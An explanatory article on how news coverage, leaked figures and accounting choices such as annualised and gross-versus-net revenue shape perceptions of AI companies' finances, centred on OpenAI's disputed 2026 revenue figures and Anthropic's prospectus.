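# How media coverage and financial narratives affect the perceived financial health of AI companies

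## The feedback loop between coverage, prices and company finances

On 4 December 2026, hours after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI, the unlisted company that makes ChatGPT, was missing its own sales targets, shares in several other companies fell sharply. SoftBank Group, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one Tokyo session, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% in New York that afternoon, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

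Few people outside a company read its accounts. Most learn about its finances from news reports, analysts' commentary and other people's interpretations of both, and they use these to decide whether to buy its shares, lend to it or sign a contract with it. Their decisions affect the share price and the terms on which the company can raise money, and the money it raises eventually changes its accounts. Economists have long disagreed about how much of a price move comes from the facts and how much from the story around them. The question matters a good deal for AI companies, which need very large sums of outside money and often publish little about their finances.

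### What financial health means for an AI company

In this section, financial health has four parts. Revenue is what customers pay. The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds the cash coming in, and it can differ a lot from the operating loss. A company that pays staff in shares records a cost without spending cash, while one that buys chips spends the cash at once and records the cost over several years. Access to new money is how willing investors and lenders are to keep supplying funds, and the price they ask.

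A company can look strong on one measure of financial health and weak on another. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times that of a year earlier, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Its adjusted operating margin, the operating result as a share of revenue with some costs left out, improved from −150% to −109%. At that margin, OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, or roughly $11 billion in the quarter. It held more than $130 billion in cash, enough to cover about three years of such losses. But it also has computing commitments of about $750 billion up to the end of the decade, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, for the Korean site iNews24. That is fifteen times OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a year) of $50 billion. Whether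 OpenAI can pay depends on future growth and on investors who have not yet committed money.

Outsiders have trouble judging such a company. It is young, so there is no record of how its sales behave in a recession. It makes losses, so investors can't compare its share price with its profit as they usually would, and its value rests almost entirely on forecasts. If it is private, it doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts, and its price mostly changes only when it sells new shares. The OpenAI margin and the missed target both became public through unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is no longer private. It raised $81 billion in a record stock market listing.

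### Fundamentals, sentiment and narrative

Fundamentals are the revenue, costs, cash and prospects that give a company its value. According to the efficient markets theory, a share's price is the best forecast of its future dividends, given all public information. If that is right, media coverage affects prices only by conveying facts.

The economist Robert Shiller objects to efficient markets theory because stock prices vary too much to be good forecasts of dividends. A good forecast must vary less than the outcome, since a forecaster whose predictions vary more is making a correctable mistake. Shiller (2003), in *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance*, compared the US stock market since 1871 with the present value of the dividends that companies later paid. The present value behaves much like a stable trend, while prices swing wildly around it. Kenneth West, who allowed for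 less orderly dividends, found that the variance of surprises in prices was four to twenty times the theoretical ceiling. Defenders of the theory replied that managers smooth dividends, which makes prices look too volatile by comparison, and that the rate at which investors discount the future changes over time. Shiller tried discount rates based on interest rates and on consumption, but neither brought the present value close to actual prices.

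The theory works better for comparing companies. Randolph Cohen, Christopher Polk and Tuomo Vuolteenaho attributed 75 to 80% of the differences between firms in book-to-market ratio (accounting value divided by market value) to differences in later profits. So investors may be fairly good at telling strong AI companies from weak ones while badly misjudging the value of AI companies as a group.

Sentiment is optimism or pessimism among investors that goes beyond what the known facts support. A narrative is a simple story about why prices or companies are rising or falling, which spreads from person to person and guides decisions. *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017) defines the term more broadly, as any "simple story or easily expressed explanation of events" that people like to repeat because it stirs others or suits their own interests. A narrative can be true. "Demand for AI is outrunning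 the supply of chips" and "AI companies are living on each other's money" are both narratives, and the evidence might support either one in a given quarter.

Shiller proposed that economists study the spread of such stories as a cause of booms and recessions, using a model borrowed from epidemiology. The model divides people into S who have not yet caught the story, I who are telling it, and R who have lost interest. The number of tellers changes at the rate cSI − rI, where c measures how readily the story spreads when people meet and r is the rate at which tellers drop it. Shiller's example starts with one teller among 100 people, with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. Each early teller then passes the story to about ten others before stopping (0.005 × 100 / 0.05), and almost everybody catches it. If the ratio c/r falls from 0.1 to below about 0.014, fewer than half do. The number of tellers rises,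 peaks and falls even though c and r never change, so a story can die out without anyone refuting it.

A narrative's contagion rate, c, need not depend much on its accuracy. In 1974 the economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew a curve on a restaurant napkin to show that tax cuts could raise revenue. The idea became popular only in 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published the napkin anecdote, and newspaper mentions peaked in 1981. Mentions rose and fell roughly as the epidemic model predicts. But one would expect the same pattern for any policy that a new government adopts and people then get used to, so the fit alone is weak evidence for the model.

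Researchers also disagree on what they are measuring. Roos and Reccius, in *Narratives in Economics*, found no generally accepted definition of an economic narrative, and noted that only part of the literature treats narratives as an active cause of anything. Taibi and Osterrieder (2026), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews*, narrowed 288 publications to 16 and concluded that researchers often reduce narratives to sentiment scores or topic counts. A count of negative words in business news may track sentiment quite well but miss the narrative, which is a claim about why things are going badly.

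A bubble is a period when prices rise far above what fundamentals can justify and later fall back, and a correction is a large fall that brings prices closer to fundamentals. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, defines a bubble by its mechanism. News of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads along with stories that justify the rise, and new buyers come in partly out of envy. The definition by price is easier to state but hard to apply at the time, because it takes years of results to know what prices the fundamentals could justify. Shiller also points out that believers in efficient markets doubt that bubbles exist, and that the bubbles people remember did not all burst for good, since US shares boomed again after the collapses of 1929, 2000 and 2007.

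### The loop, stage by stage

The loop begins with figures, such as a quarter's revenue or a missed target. Journalists and analysts turn them into coverage, choosing which fact goes first and what to compare it with, a choice known as framing. Readers form beliefs about where the company is heading, and investors trade on those beliefs, which moves the share price. A company whose shares have doubled can raise the same sum by giving up half as large a stake, and lenders who see a high share price may accept a lower return, so the cost of capital falls. The company spends the money on chips, data centres and staff. Its costs rise quickly, and its revenue rises later if all goes well, which gives journalists and analysts new figures to cover.

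Coverage and prices can also feed each other directly, because price moves are themselves news. Shiller wrote in 2003 that when prices rise, the winners attract attention, people talk, and theories of a "new era" appear that justify the rise and bring in more buyers, who push prices up again. He quoted a Dutch pamphlet of 1637 in which one character tells a doubter about weavers who grew rich on tulip bulbs. The same process can also drive prices down. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reproduced some of this process in experimental markets, which generated bubbles consistent with this kind of trading. This direct loop can take hours, while the full loop through financing and construction takes months or years.

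Coverage of a private company affects market prices partly through the shares of related public companies. An investor who loses faith in OpenAI cannot sell its shares on an exchange, but can sell shares in SoftBank, CoreWeave or a chipmaker. This is one reason a report about one company's sales can move the share prices of others.

### A toy model of feedback strength

A very simple model makes it easier to think about how much the loop adds. It is an illustration and estimates nothing. Suppose a first shock moves a price by x, and every move returns a fraction g of itself as a further move, through coverage or financing. The second move is gx, the third is g²x, and so on. For g between 0 and 1 the total is

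x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

Suppose the first fall is 10% and each fall causes another that is g times as large. If g is 0.2, the later falls are 2%, 0.4%, 0.08% and so on, and the total is 12.5%. If g is 0.5, they are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and the total is 20%. (The model adds percentages, which is crude for large falls.) Feedback accounts for 2.5 of the 12.5 points in the first case and 10 of the 20 in the second, so its share of the total equals g. If anyone could measure g, they would know how much of a move came from the loop.

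As g approaches 1, the total fall grows without limit. An initial 10% fall becomes 50% at g = 0.8 and 100% at g = 0.9. A 100% fall would wipe out the company, a sign that the model is no longer valid at that point. Small errors in g change the result a lot when g is near 1 and very little when it is near zero. g can also be negative, for example if bargain hunters buy whenever prices drop. At g = −0.2, the 10% fall ends up as 8.3%.

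The shares passed on by successive links multiply, so three links that each pass on half of a movement return only an eighth of it, and one very weak link makes the whole path weak. The effects of parallel paths add. If a news path returns 0.1 and a financing path returns 0.2, g is 0.3 and a 10% fall becomes 14.3%, although the financing part may arrive a year later. Estimating g therefore requires measuring how much each link passes on.

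The extra price move caused by feedback may not last. Shiller's 2003 paper contains a more careful version of the model, in which investors respond to past price changes but gradually forget them. A lasting shock of x first moves the price by x/(1 − g), as above, and then the extra part fades until only x remains. With g = 0.5, a lasting shock of −10 takes a share from 100 down to 80 and then back up to 90. The share should recover this way if the extra fall was pure sentiment. If the fall made the company pay more for capital or cancel a data centre, the fundamentals have changed and the share may stay at 80.

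Share prices mostly do not keep moving in the same direction day after day. Shiller argues that feedback can still exist, because investors who react to months of past prices leave almost no trace in daily price changes. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman found that shares which had done exceptionally well for six months beat the worst performers by 12% over the following year, while Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found that shares which had done best over three years tended to do badly over the next three. Feedback that pushes prices too far and then fades would produce this pattern, but so might a slow reaction to real news followed by a reversal with another cause, and neither study measured media coverage.

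Physicists and statisticians have tried to estimate a close relative of g directly. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, modeled price changes in a futures contract on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, the way seismologists model earthquakes and aftershocks. They estimated the branching ratio, the average number of further price changes that each one sets off. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes this ratio as the fraction of all price changes caused by earlier ones. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, used a different estimator and found a best-fitting value of 1, both at the time and in the recent past. Taken at face value, that would mean nearly all price changes come from other price changes.

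These papers do not show that g for AI shares is near 1. The branching ratio counts small price changes but ignores their size, and Filimonov and Sornette attribute the short-term effect mainly to trading algorithms, which can act without media coverage. Still, the papers show that feedback can be strong in a heavily traded market, and that estimates depend on the method.

### Telling a cause from a common cause

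The main difficulty in measuring g is that coverage and prices move together even when neither affects the other. For example, when a company's sales stall, journalists write about it and investors sell. If the investors would have sold anyway after reading the same fact in a regulatory filing, the coverage had no effect on the price. Prices can also affect coverage, since a sharp fall can prompt an article. Shiller conceded in 2017 that nobody had run a controlled experiment to prove that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that reverse causality is hard to rule out.

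In the toy model, a 20% fall occurs if the facts justified a 20% fall and g was zero, if they justified 16% and g was 0.2, or if they justified 10% and g was 0.5. The price chart on the day is identical in all three cases. A later recovery to −10% would point towards the last case, but by then new facts will also have moved the price.

Causes are even harder to separate on real trading days, because several arrive together. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) records that on 4 December investors also learned that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was likely to miss a filing deadline, a day after senators had questioned its chief executive, and that US employers had cut jobs. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* attributed the fall to OpenAI's revenue numbers, while the Associated Press named Nvidia as the heaviest weight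 on the market. These explanations are narratives too, and readers act on them the next morning. Timing helps a little in separating the causes. SoftBank's reversal in Tokyo was over before the US job figures came out, so the figures cannot explain it.

Better evidence comes from occasions when a story changed but the financial facts did not. William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Shiller found such a case in a long-running survey of US investors. Investors gave a higher probability of a stock market crash if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of their home in the previous 30 days. A local earthquake has almost no bearing on corporate profits, so the facts can hardly explain the change in belief. The survey result covers only beliefs, however, and doesn't show whether the frightened investors sold anything.

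## How figures about AI companies' finances reach the public

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must file a report every quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The largest companies have 40 days from the end of the quarter. Once a year, the company files a fuller report with accounts checked by an outside auditor. It must also announce major events, usually within four business days, and generally may not give important figures to favoured investors before everyone else. Missing a deadline can be costly. Nvidia's expected filing delay was one of several pieces of bad news on 4 December, when its shares fell 7.81%, according to Xinhua.

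A private company in the US has none of these duties. It shows its accounts to its investors, usually in confidence, and decides how much to tell the public. When the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, many other people want to see the figures, and some of them become public.

Some figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic gave its annualised revenue as $14 billion when it raised money in February 2026 and as $47 billion when it raised more in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out that before Anthropic filed for its listing, it had published no other part of its income statement, including quarterly revenue, net income and gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service). A company that chooses which figure to release and when will probably choose what suits it. Newsquawk's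 *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* describes such releases as a normal way for companies and their bankers to anchor expectations before a listing.

Other figures leak from presentations to investors. A company raising money shows its numbers to many potential investors, and one of them may talk to a reporter. The reporter may get a number without the footnote that explains it, and the source may already own shares and want the price to rise. Leaks can still be fairly accurate. Anthropic had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $11.6 billion.

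Public companies that own part of a private company also disclose information about it in their financial reports. Amazon reported a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares for the quarter to June, because Anthropic had sold new shares at a higher price. The gain reflects the price in that funding round, so it is not independent evidence of Anthropic's value.

### Annualised revenue

News reports about a private AI company's finances usually give its annualised revenue. The simplest way to calculate this is to multiply one month's revenue by 12. A company that took in $4 billion in September has annualised revenue of $48 billion, even if it took in only $25 billion over the past twelve months.

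Multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve is useful when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the 2025 total is almost useless as a guide to its present size. But the method assumes that the next eleven months will look like the last one, and that assumption can fail in several ways.

Suppose a company sells $1 billion a month, and in one month a customer's one-off project brings in another $0.5 billion. Its annualised revenue rises from $12 billion to $18 billion. If the other eleven months are normal, its actual revenue for the year is $12.5 billion.

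Seasons have a similar effect. With no underlying growth, the same company might take $0.8 billion in August, when customers are on holiday, and $1.1 billion in October, when they are busy. Its annualised revenue would rise from $9.6 billion to $13.2 billion, or 37.5%, in two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that AI use is seasonally weak in the third quarter. These claims are hard to check because a company's summers are not comparable when its sales multiply every year.

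Companies also use different formulas to annualize revenue. According to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, whereas some months have 20 working days and others 23. With $4 billion of usage-based sales and $0.5 billion of subscriptions, this formula gives 13 × 4 + 12 × 0.5 = $58 billion, while multiplying the combined $4.5 billion by 12 gives $54 billion.

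A change in how revenue is calculated can exaggerate or hide growth. In August 2026 Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that this figure included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its own cloud customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Comparing it with a later figure that excluded this income would understate OpenAI's growth.

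Journalists often add to the confusion by using "annual recurring revenue" as a synonym for run-rate revenue. "Annual recurring revenue" comes from software companies that sell subscriptions under contract, but much of an AI company's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, makes this point about Anthropic, whose computing bills are largely fixed.

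Quarterly revenue is a useful check on annualised figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue for July 2026 was about $65 billion, which implies about $5.4 billion in that month. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was $16.8 billion, so August and September averaged about $5.7 billion. The quarter's total was 45% above the previous quarter's, but sales hardly grew after July, so most of that increase reflects growth that had already happened by then.

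### Gross and net revenue

AI companies sell part of their service through cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep a share of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud partner, the partner keeps $20, and it costs the AI company $50 to provide the service.

| | Gross method | Net method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share, as an expense | $20 | none |
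| Cost of the service | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

The sale produces $30 of profit and $30 of cash under either method. But revenue is 25% higher under the gross method, at $100 instead of $80, and investors often value young companies at a multiple of revenue. At 20 times revenue, this sale adds $2,000 to the company's value under the gross method and $1,600 under the net method. An investor who applies the same multiple to both companies will overpay for the one that reports gross.

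US accounting rules allow both methods. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on the company's role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic regards itself as the seller and the cloud providers as its distributors, so it records the full $100 and lists the partner's share under sales and marketing costs, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales.

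The gross and net methods give modestly different revenue figures for Anthropic. A Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of each dollar it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. At those rates, the payments equal about 8% of total revenue, so $65 billion under the gross method becomes about $60 billion under the net method.

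### The $70 billion and the $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, on the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion and had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with the finances and had not been able to learn what OpenAI was spending. Other outlets repeated the revenue figure, some as $68 billion. OpenAI was raising money at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

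On 8 October the *Financial Times*, which had seen documents OpenAI shared with its backers, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Mills then attributed the higher figure to an attempt to "gross up" revenue, because investors wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's.

News reports differed on who had grossed up the figure. The *Financial Times* attributed it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison", and a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated nearly $70 billion to investors at a separate event. The Information attributed the figure to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that annualised revenue had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September. It also reported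 that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures. As a private company, OpenAI was not obliged to publish more accurate figures.

The Information's version suggests that the investor mistakenly applied 70% growth to $40 billion, the last widely reported figure before September, to get exactly $68 billion. The $40 billion dated from mid-August, so it already included much of the quarter's growth, and it also included the old Microsoft income. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the accounts in which somebody deliberately added partner sales.

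OpenAI's revenue for the quarter ending in September fits the lower annualised figure, $50 billion, better than $70 billion. According to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), the company told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% in the quarter. If it reached $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $28 billion at the end of June, and steady growth would have produced about $10.5 billion of revenue over the quarter. The same growth to $70 billion would have produced about $14.6 billion. The actual figure, which came out in December, was $10 billion.

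The accounting method also affects which company looks bigger. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion under the gross method and perhaps $62 billion under the net method. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than Anthropic's when grossed up, at $70 billion, but much lower under the net method, at $50 billion.

Share prices fell on the day of the *Financial Times* report. Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, lost 5.5%, CoreWeave 8%, Intel 5.3% and Nvidia 2.9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August. It had already opened lower, and it fell faster after the report appeared.

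### Whether investors learned anything on 8 October

OpenAI's customers, contracts and bank balance did not change that day. The gap came from how sales were counted, and the profit on a sale is the same under either method. According to the report, OpenAI's business with companies had more than doubled in the quarter. If investors were reacting only to the accounting difference, the fall reflected sentiment, and prices should have recovered once people understood the accounting.

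But until that day the public had no explanation of how the $70 billion figure was calculated. An Oracle shareholder who took it at face value would have believed that OpenAI received $70 billion a year that it could use to pay Oracle. OpenAI cannot pay Oracle with money that a cloud partner keeps, so the new figure of $50 billion was the relevant one for this shareholder.

The gap is also too wide for an ordinary partner's share to explain. If OpenAI's partners kept 16% of each sale, as Anthropic's do, they would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year for their share to add $20 billion. That is far more than the $70 billion total. So either the partners keep a much larger part of each sale, or the estimate included sales that bring OpenAI little or nothing, such as, perhaps, Microsoft's sales to its own customers. Those sales are evidence of demand for OpenAI's models, but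 they don't help OpenAI pay its bills if it gets none of the money.

However, a careful investor could have worked out most of this earlier. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. Growth of 70% would bring that to about $46 billion, well short of $70 billion. Anyone who knew the quarterly figure and read the Axios scoop had reason to suspect that the two numbers were calculated differently. If enough investors had done this calculation, prices on 8 October should hardly have moved.

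The pattern of share price falls is some evidence that the news mattered, because companies that depend on OpenAI's payments, such as CoreWeave and Oracle, fell much more than Nvidia, which sells to nearly everyone. But Intel fell almost as much as Oracle, which suggests investors may instead have been selling anything connected with AI.

Later events don't settle it either. On 9 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, so any later recovery in prices could have been a response to that forecast. By the end of November, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion. A steady climb from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have reached about $63 billion by then, so OpenAI was roughly 20% behind, which matches the shortfall *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December. People who sold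 in October turned out to be right about OpenAI's sales, but they could not have learned about the slowdown from the October report, which showed fast growth up to the end of September.

Bookkeeping therefore explains only part of the fall, though nobody can say how much of it the facts justified. Some of the fall may have reversed an earlier mistake. If the $70 billion report pushed share prices up on 29 September, the correction would have brought them back down. Neither move would have happened if the first report had stated the method.

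### What a prospectus settles and what it leaves out

A private company that wants to list its shares in the US has to file a prospectus with the SEC on Form S-1. It can first submit drafts confidentially, but it must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to large investors. Anthropic filed confidentially at the start of June 2026 and OpenAI a week later, according to PitchBook (2026). Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reported that OpenAI has postponed its listing. The public therefore still depends on leaks for OpenAI's accounts.

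PitchBook's analysts had identified five gaps between what people knew about Anthropic and what an investor would need to justify its $965 billion valuation. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst listed audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and dependence on large customers as missing information. Anthropic's prospectus later supplied much of this information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, found that the five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, which leaked figures for annualised revenue would not have shown.

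The prospectus also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the same six months. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company also took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent.

Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, comes from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When Anthropic's value rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic, although no money left the company. The adjusted profit leaves out staff pay in shares and non-cash charitable donations. Paying staff in shares reduces existing shareholders' stake, so there is a good case for preferring the operating loss as a measure of the business. The cash figure was more useful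 for judging whether Anthropic could pay its bills.

Anthropic could pay its bills in that half-year, but they will grow. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion. Anthropic must pay 70% of that, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a draft Reuters saw in September gave $518 billion. Even with a published document, readers can reach different totals depending on the date and on which contracts they include.

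A prospectus is more reliable than a leak, partly because investors can sue a company over false statements in it. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover page that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. Auditors check a company's annual accounts in full but usually give half-year accounts only a lighter review.

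Anthropic's detailed accounts also stopped at the end of June, so they left out the third quarter, when growth slowed. Investors studying the most complete document about the company had to learn of the slowdown from Bloomberg, which reported the $16.8 billion figure for that quarter. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding the results. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely because 26 days is too short to prepare full accounts to the standard of a prospectus, and he expected the figures in the next version. His explanation seems more likely.

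## How journalists choose and frame stories about AI finances

The *Financial Times* reported on 8 October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $50 billion, that earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion, and that the higher figure came from an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does. Other newsrooms had to choose which of these facts to put first and what to compare it with. Their headlines differ so much that a reader could think they describe different events.

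### One revenue figure, many headlines

The headline of *OpenAI年化收入口径分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 观点新媒体, gave OpenAI's annualized revenue as nearly $70 billion gross and nearly $50 billion net. Someone who read only the headline would learn that there are two ways of counting revenue and might not notice any bad news. Mills, writing for Axios, one of the outlets that had reported the $70 billion figure in September, put the $20 billion gap in the headline but explained the accounting in the opening sentence.

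OpenAI had given the figure to its investors in documents, and journalists described this with different verbs. The Irish Times accurately used "tells" in *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Baystreet.ca's *OpenAI's Revised Revenue Figure Sinks A.I. Stocks* stated that OpenAI had "announced" a revised figure, although the company had made no announcement and did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. Wilkins (2026) went furthest in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*, on the technology site Futurism, with a headline in which OpenAI "Admits to Massive Financial Failure".

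Wilkins is more careful further down, and warns that outsiders can't be sure what is happening inside a private company. But the article describes annualised revenue as a guess at a company's income for the year, when the $50 billion was recent sales scaled up to a year. Its summary says OpenAI cut its revenue expectations for 2026, but the documents show no cut to any forecast. Wilkins also cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that the AI industry needs $6 trillion of annual revenue by 2031 to justify its spending on data centres, and adds that this goal is now $20 billion further away. That is a third of 1% of $6 trillion. If the accounting explanation is right, customers were still paying the $20 billion and OpenAI's partners were keeping it, so the industry's total revenue had not changed.

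The choice of comparison matters as much as the wording. The table compares the same $50 billion with four other figures. The start-of-year figure comes from the Reuters story on KSL, a Utah news site.

| Compared with | Annualised revenue | OpenAI's $50 billion is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI at the start of 2026 | $20 billion | 150% higher |
| OpenAI at the end of June | $28 billion to $29 billion | at least 70% higher |
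| OpenAI's figure in the September reports | about $70 billion | 29% lower |
| Anthropic in July, counted gross | about $65 billion | 23% lower |

All four comparisons are arithmetically correct. The first two show how fast sales grew, while the other two mix gross and net revenue. Most English-language headlines used the September figure, understandably, because the gap was the news. But few readers would have guessed from those headlines that annualised revenue had grown by at least 70% in three months.

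One newsroom can also frame the same story in more than one way. The web address of the Reuters story on KSL still contains the words "20 billion less than previously signaled", probably from its first headline, but by that evening the headline opened with revenue nearing $50 billion. The main headline of Dina's article for The Next Web is about OpenAI expecting $70 billion by the end of the year, but the title shown in shared links is about the revenue gap.

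These articles can have done little to cause the fall in share prices on 8 October. Mills's appeared ten minutes before trading closed in New York. Wheatley's, whose headline describes AI stocks as crumbling, came out nearly five hours after the close, and Wilkins's the next morning. Eight minutes before Wilkins's article appeared, Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) noted that futures on US technology shares (contracts that investors can trade before the market opens) had rebounded. Wilkins wrote that investors were taking the new figure as a sign of weak demand for AI, and cited as evidence the previous day's losses, which had begun as a reaction to an earlier report.

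Outlets also differed in how they explained the fall. Oil prices jumped the same day, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026) named oil first and OpenAI second. The broad S&P 500 fell only 0.47%, much less than the technology-heavy Nasdaq. This fits bad news about technology better than an oil shock, though both may have contributed.

When OpenAI's actual revenue for the quarter came out, it was up nearly 50% on the previous quarter, and The Information ran the headline *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. In October, headlines about the same quarter's sales had been about a failure.

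A handful of headlines can show how differently journalists could frame the same facts, but not which frame was most common or whether any headline changed what an investor did. Researchers have measured several of the pressures that push journalists toward one frame or another, mostly in coverage of ordinary listed companies.

### Publicity and access

Companies hire investor relations firms to deal with shareholders and the press, and to help them get favourable coverage. In *Selective Publicity and Stock Prices* (2012), David Solomon found that the media covered these clients' good press releases more than their bad ones, which raised the clients' share returns when they announced good news. Their returns were significantly lower around earnings announcements, where the numbers are hard to spin. Solomon suggests that favourable coverage raises investors' expectations, and that investors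 are then disappointed by the earnings figures.

Private AI companies publish few hard numbers, so expectations can build for longer before anything tests them. The reports about OpenAI in September and October look like Solomon's pattern, with a flattering number followed by a disappointing one. But accounts of where the $70 billion came from conflict, and only some involve the company.

Sources also use publicity to counter bad news that is already out. Hürriyet Daily News described an "apparent pushback" in October, when a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the earlier figure had counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, including one with Nvidia. The explanation may well be true, but readers could not tell whether the person was speaking for OpenAI, for one of its investors or only for themselves.

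Reporters' dependence on their sources may affect what they write. *The Role of the Media in a Bubble* (Campbell, Turner and Walker, 2012) summarises an argument by the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales that journalists and their sources make an implicit trade, in which the source provides private information and the journalist gives the company's news a positive spin. Dyck and Zingales expect the trade to be worth more in a boom, which would make coverage most favourable when prices are highest. The press learns about private AI companies' finances largely from unnamed sources, so the argument should apply fairly strongly to them. But the two most damaging OpenAI stories of late 2026 also came from unnamed sources or leaked documents. Some people who know a company's figures have no interest in flattering it, and a reporter with several sources depends less on each one.

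### Advertising

In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz examined recommendations of mutual funds (funds that pool many people's savings) in three personal finance magazines and two national newspapers. The magazines were more likely to mention a fund favourably if it had previously advertised with them, after allowing for the fund's characteristics, total advertising and past mentions. Reuter and Zitzewitz found no such link in the newspapers. A favourable mention brought the fund more money from savers but did not predict better returns. The bias seems to have done readers little harm, because the funds that the magazines would have recommended without it went on to perform about as well.

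Local newspapers have more to lose than national ones if a local company stops advertising. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Gurun and Butler, 2012) found that local media used fewer negative words in stories about local companies than in stories about companies elsewhere. Part of the difference was associated with how much the local companies spent on advertising there. Unusually favourable coverage was also associated with higher share values, especially for companies that were small, followed by few analysts or owned mostly by individuals. Big chipmakers and cloud companies are the opposite in nearly all these respects, so advertising probably matters less for them.

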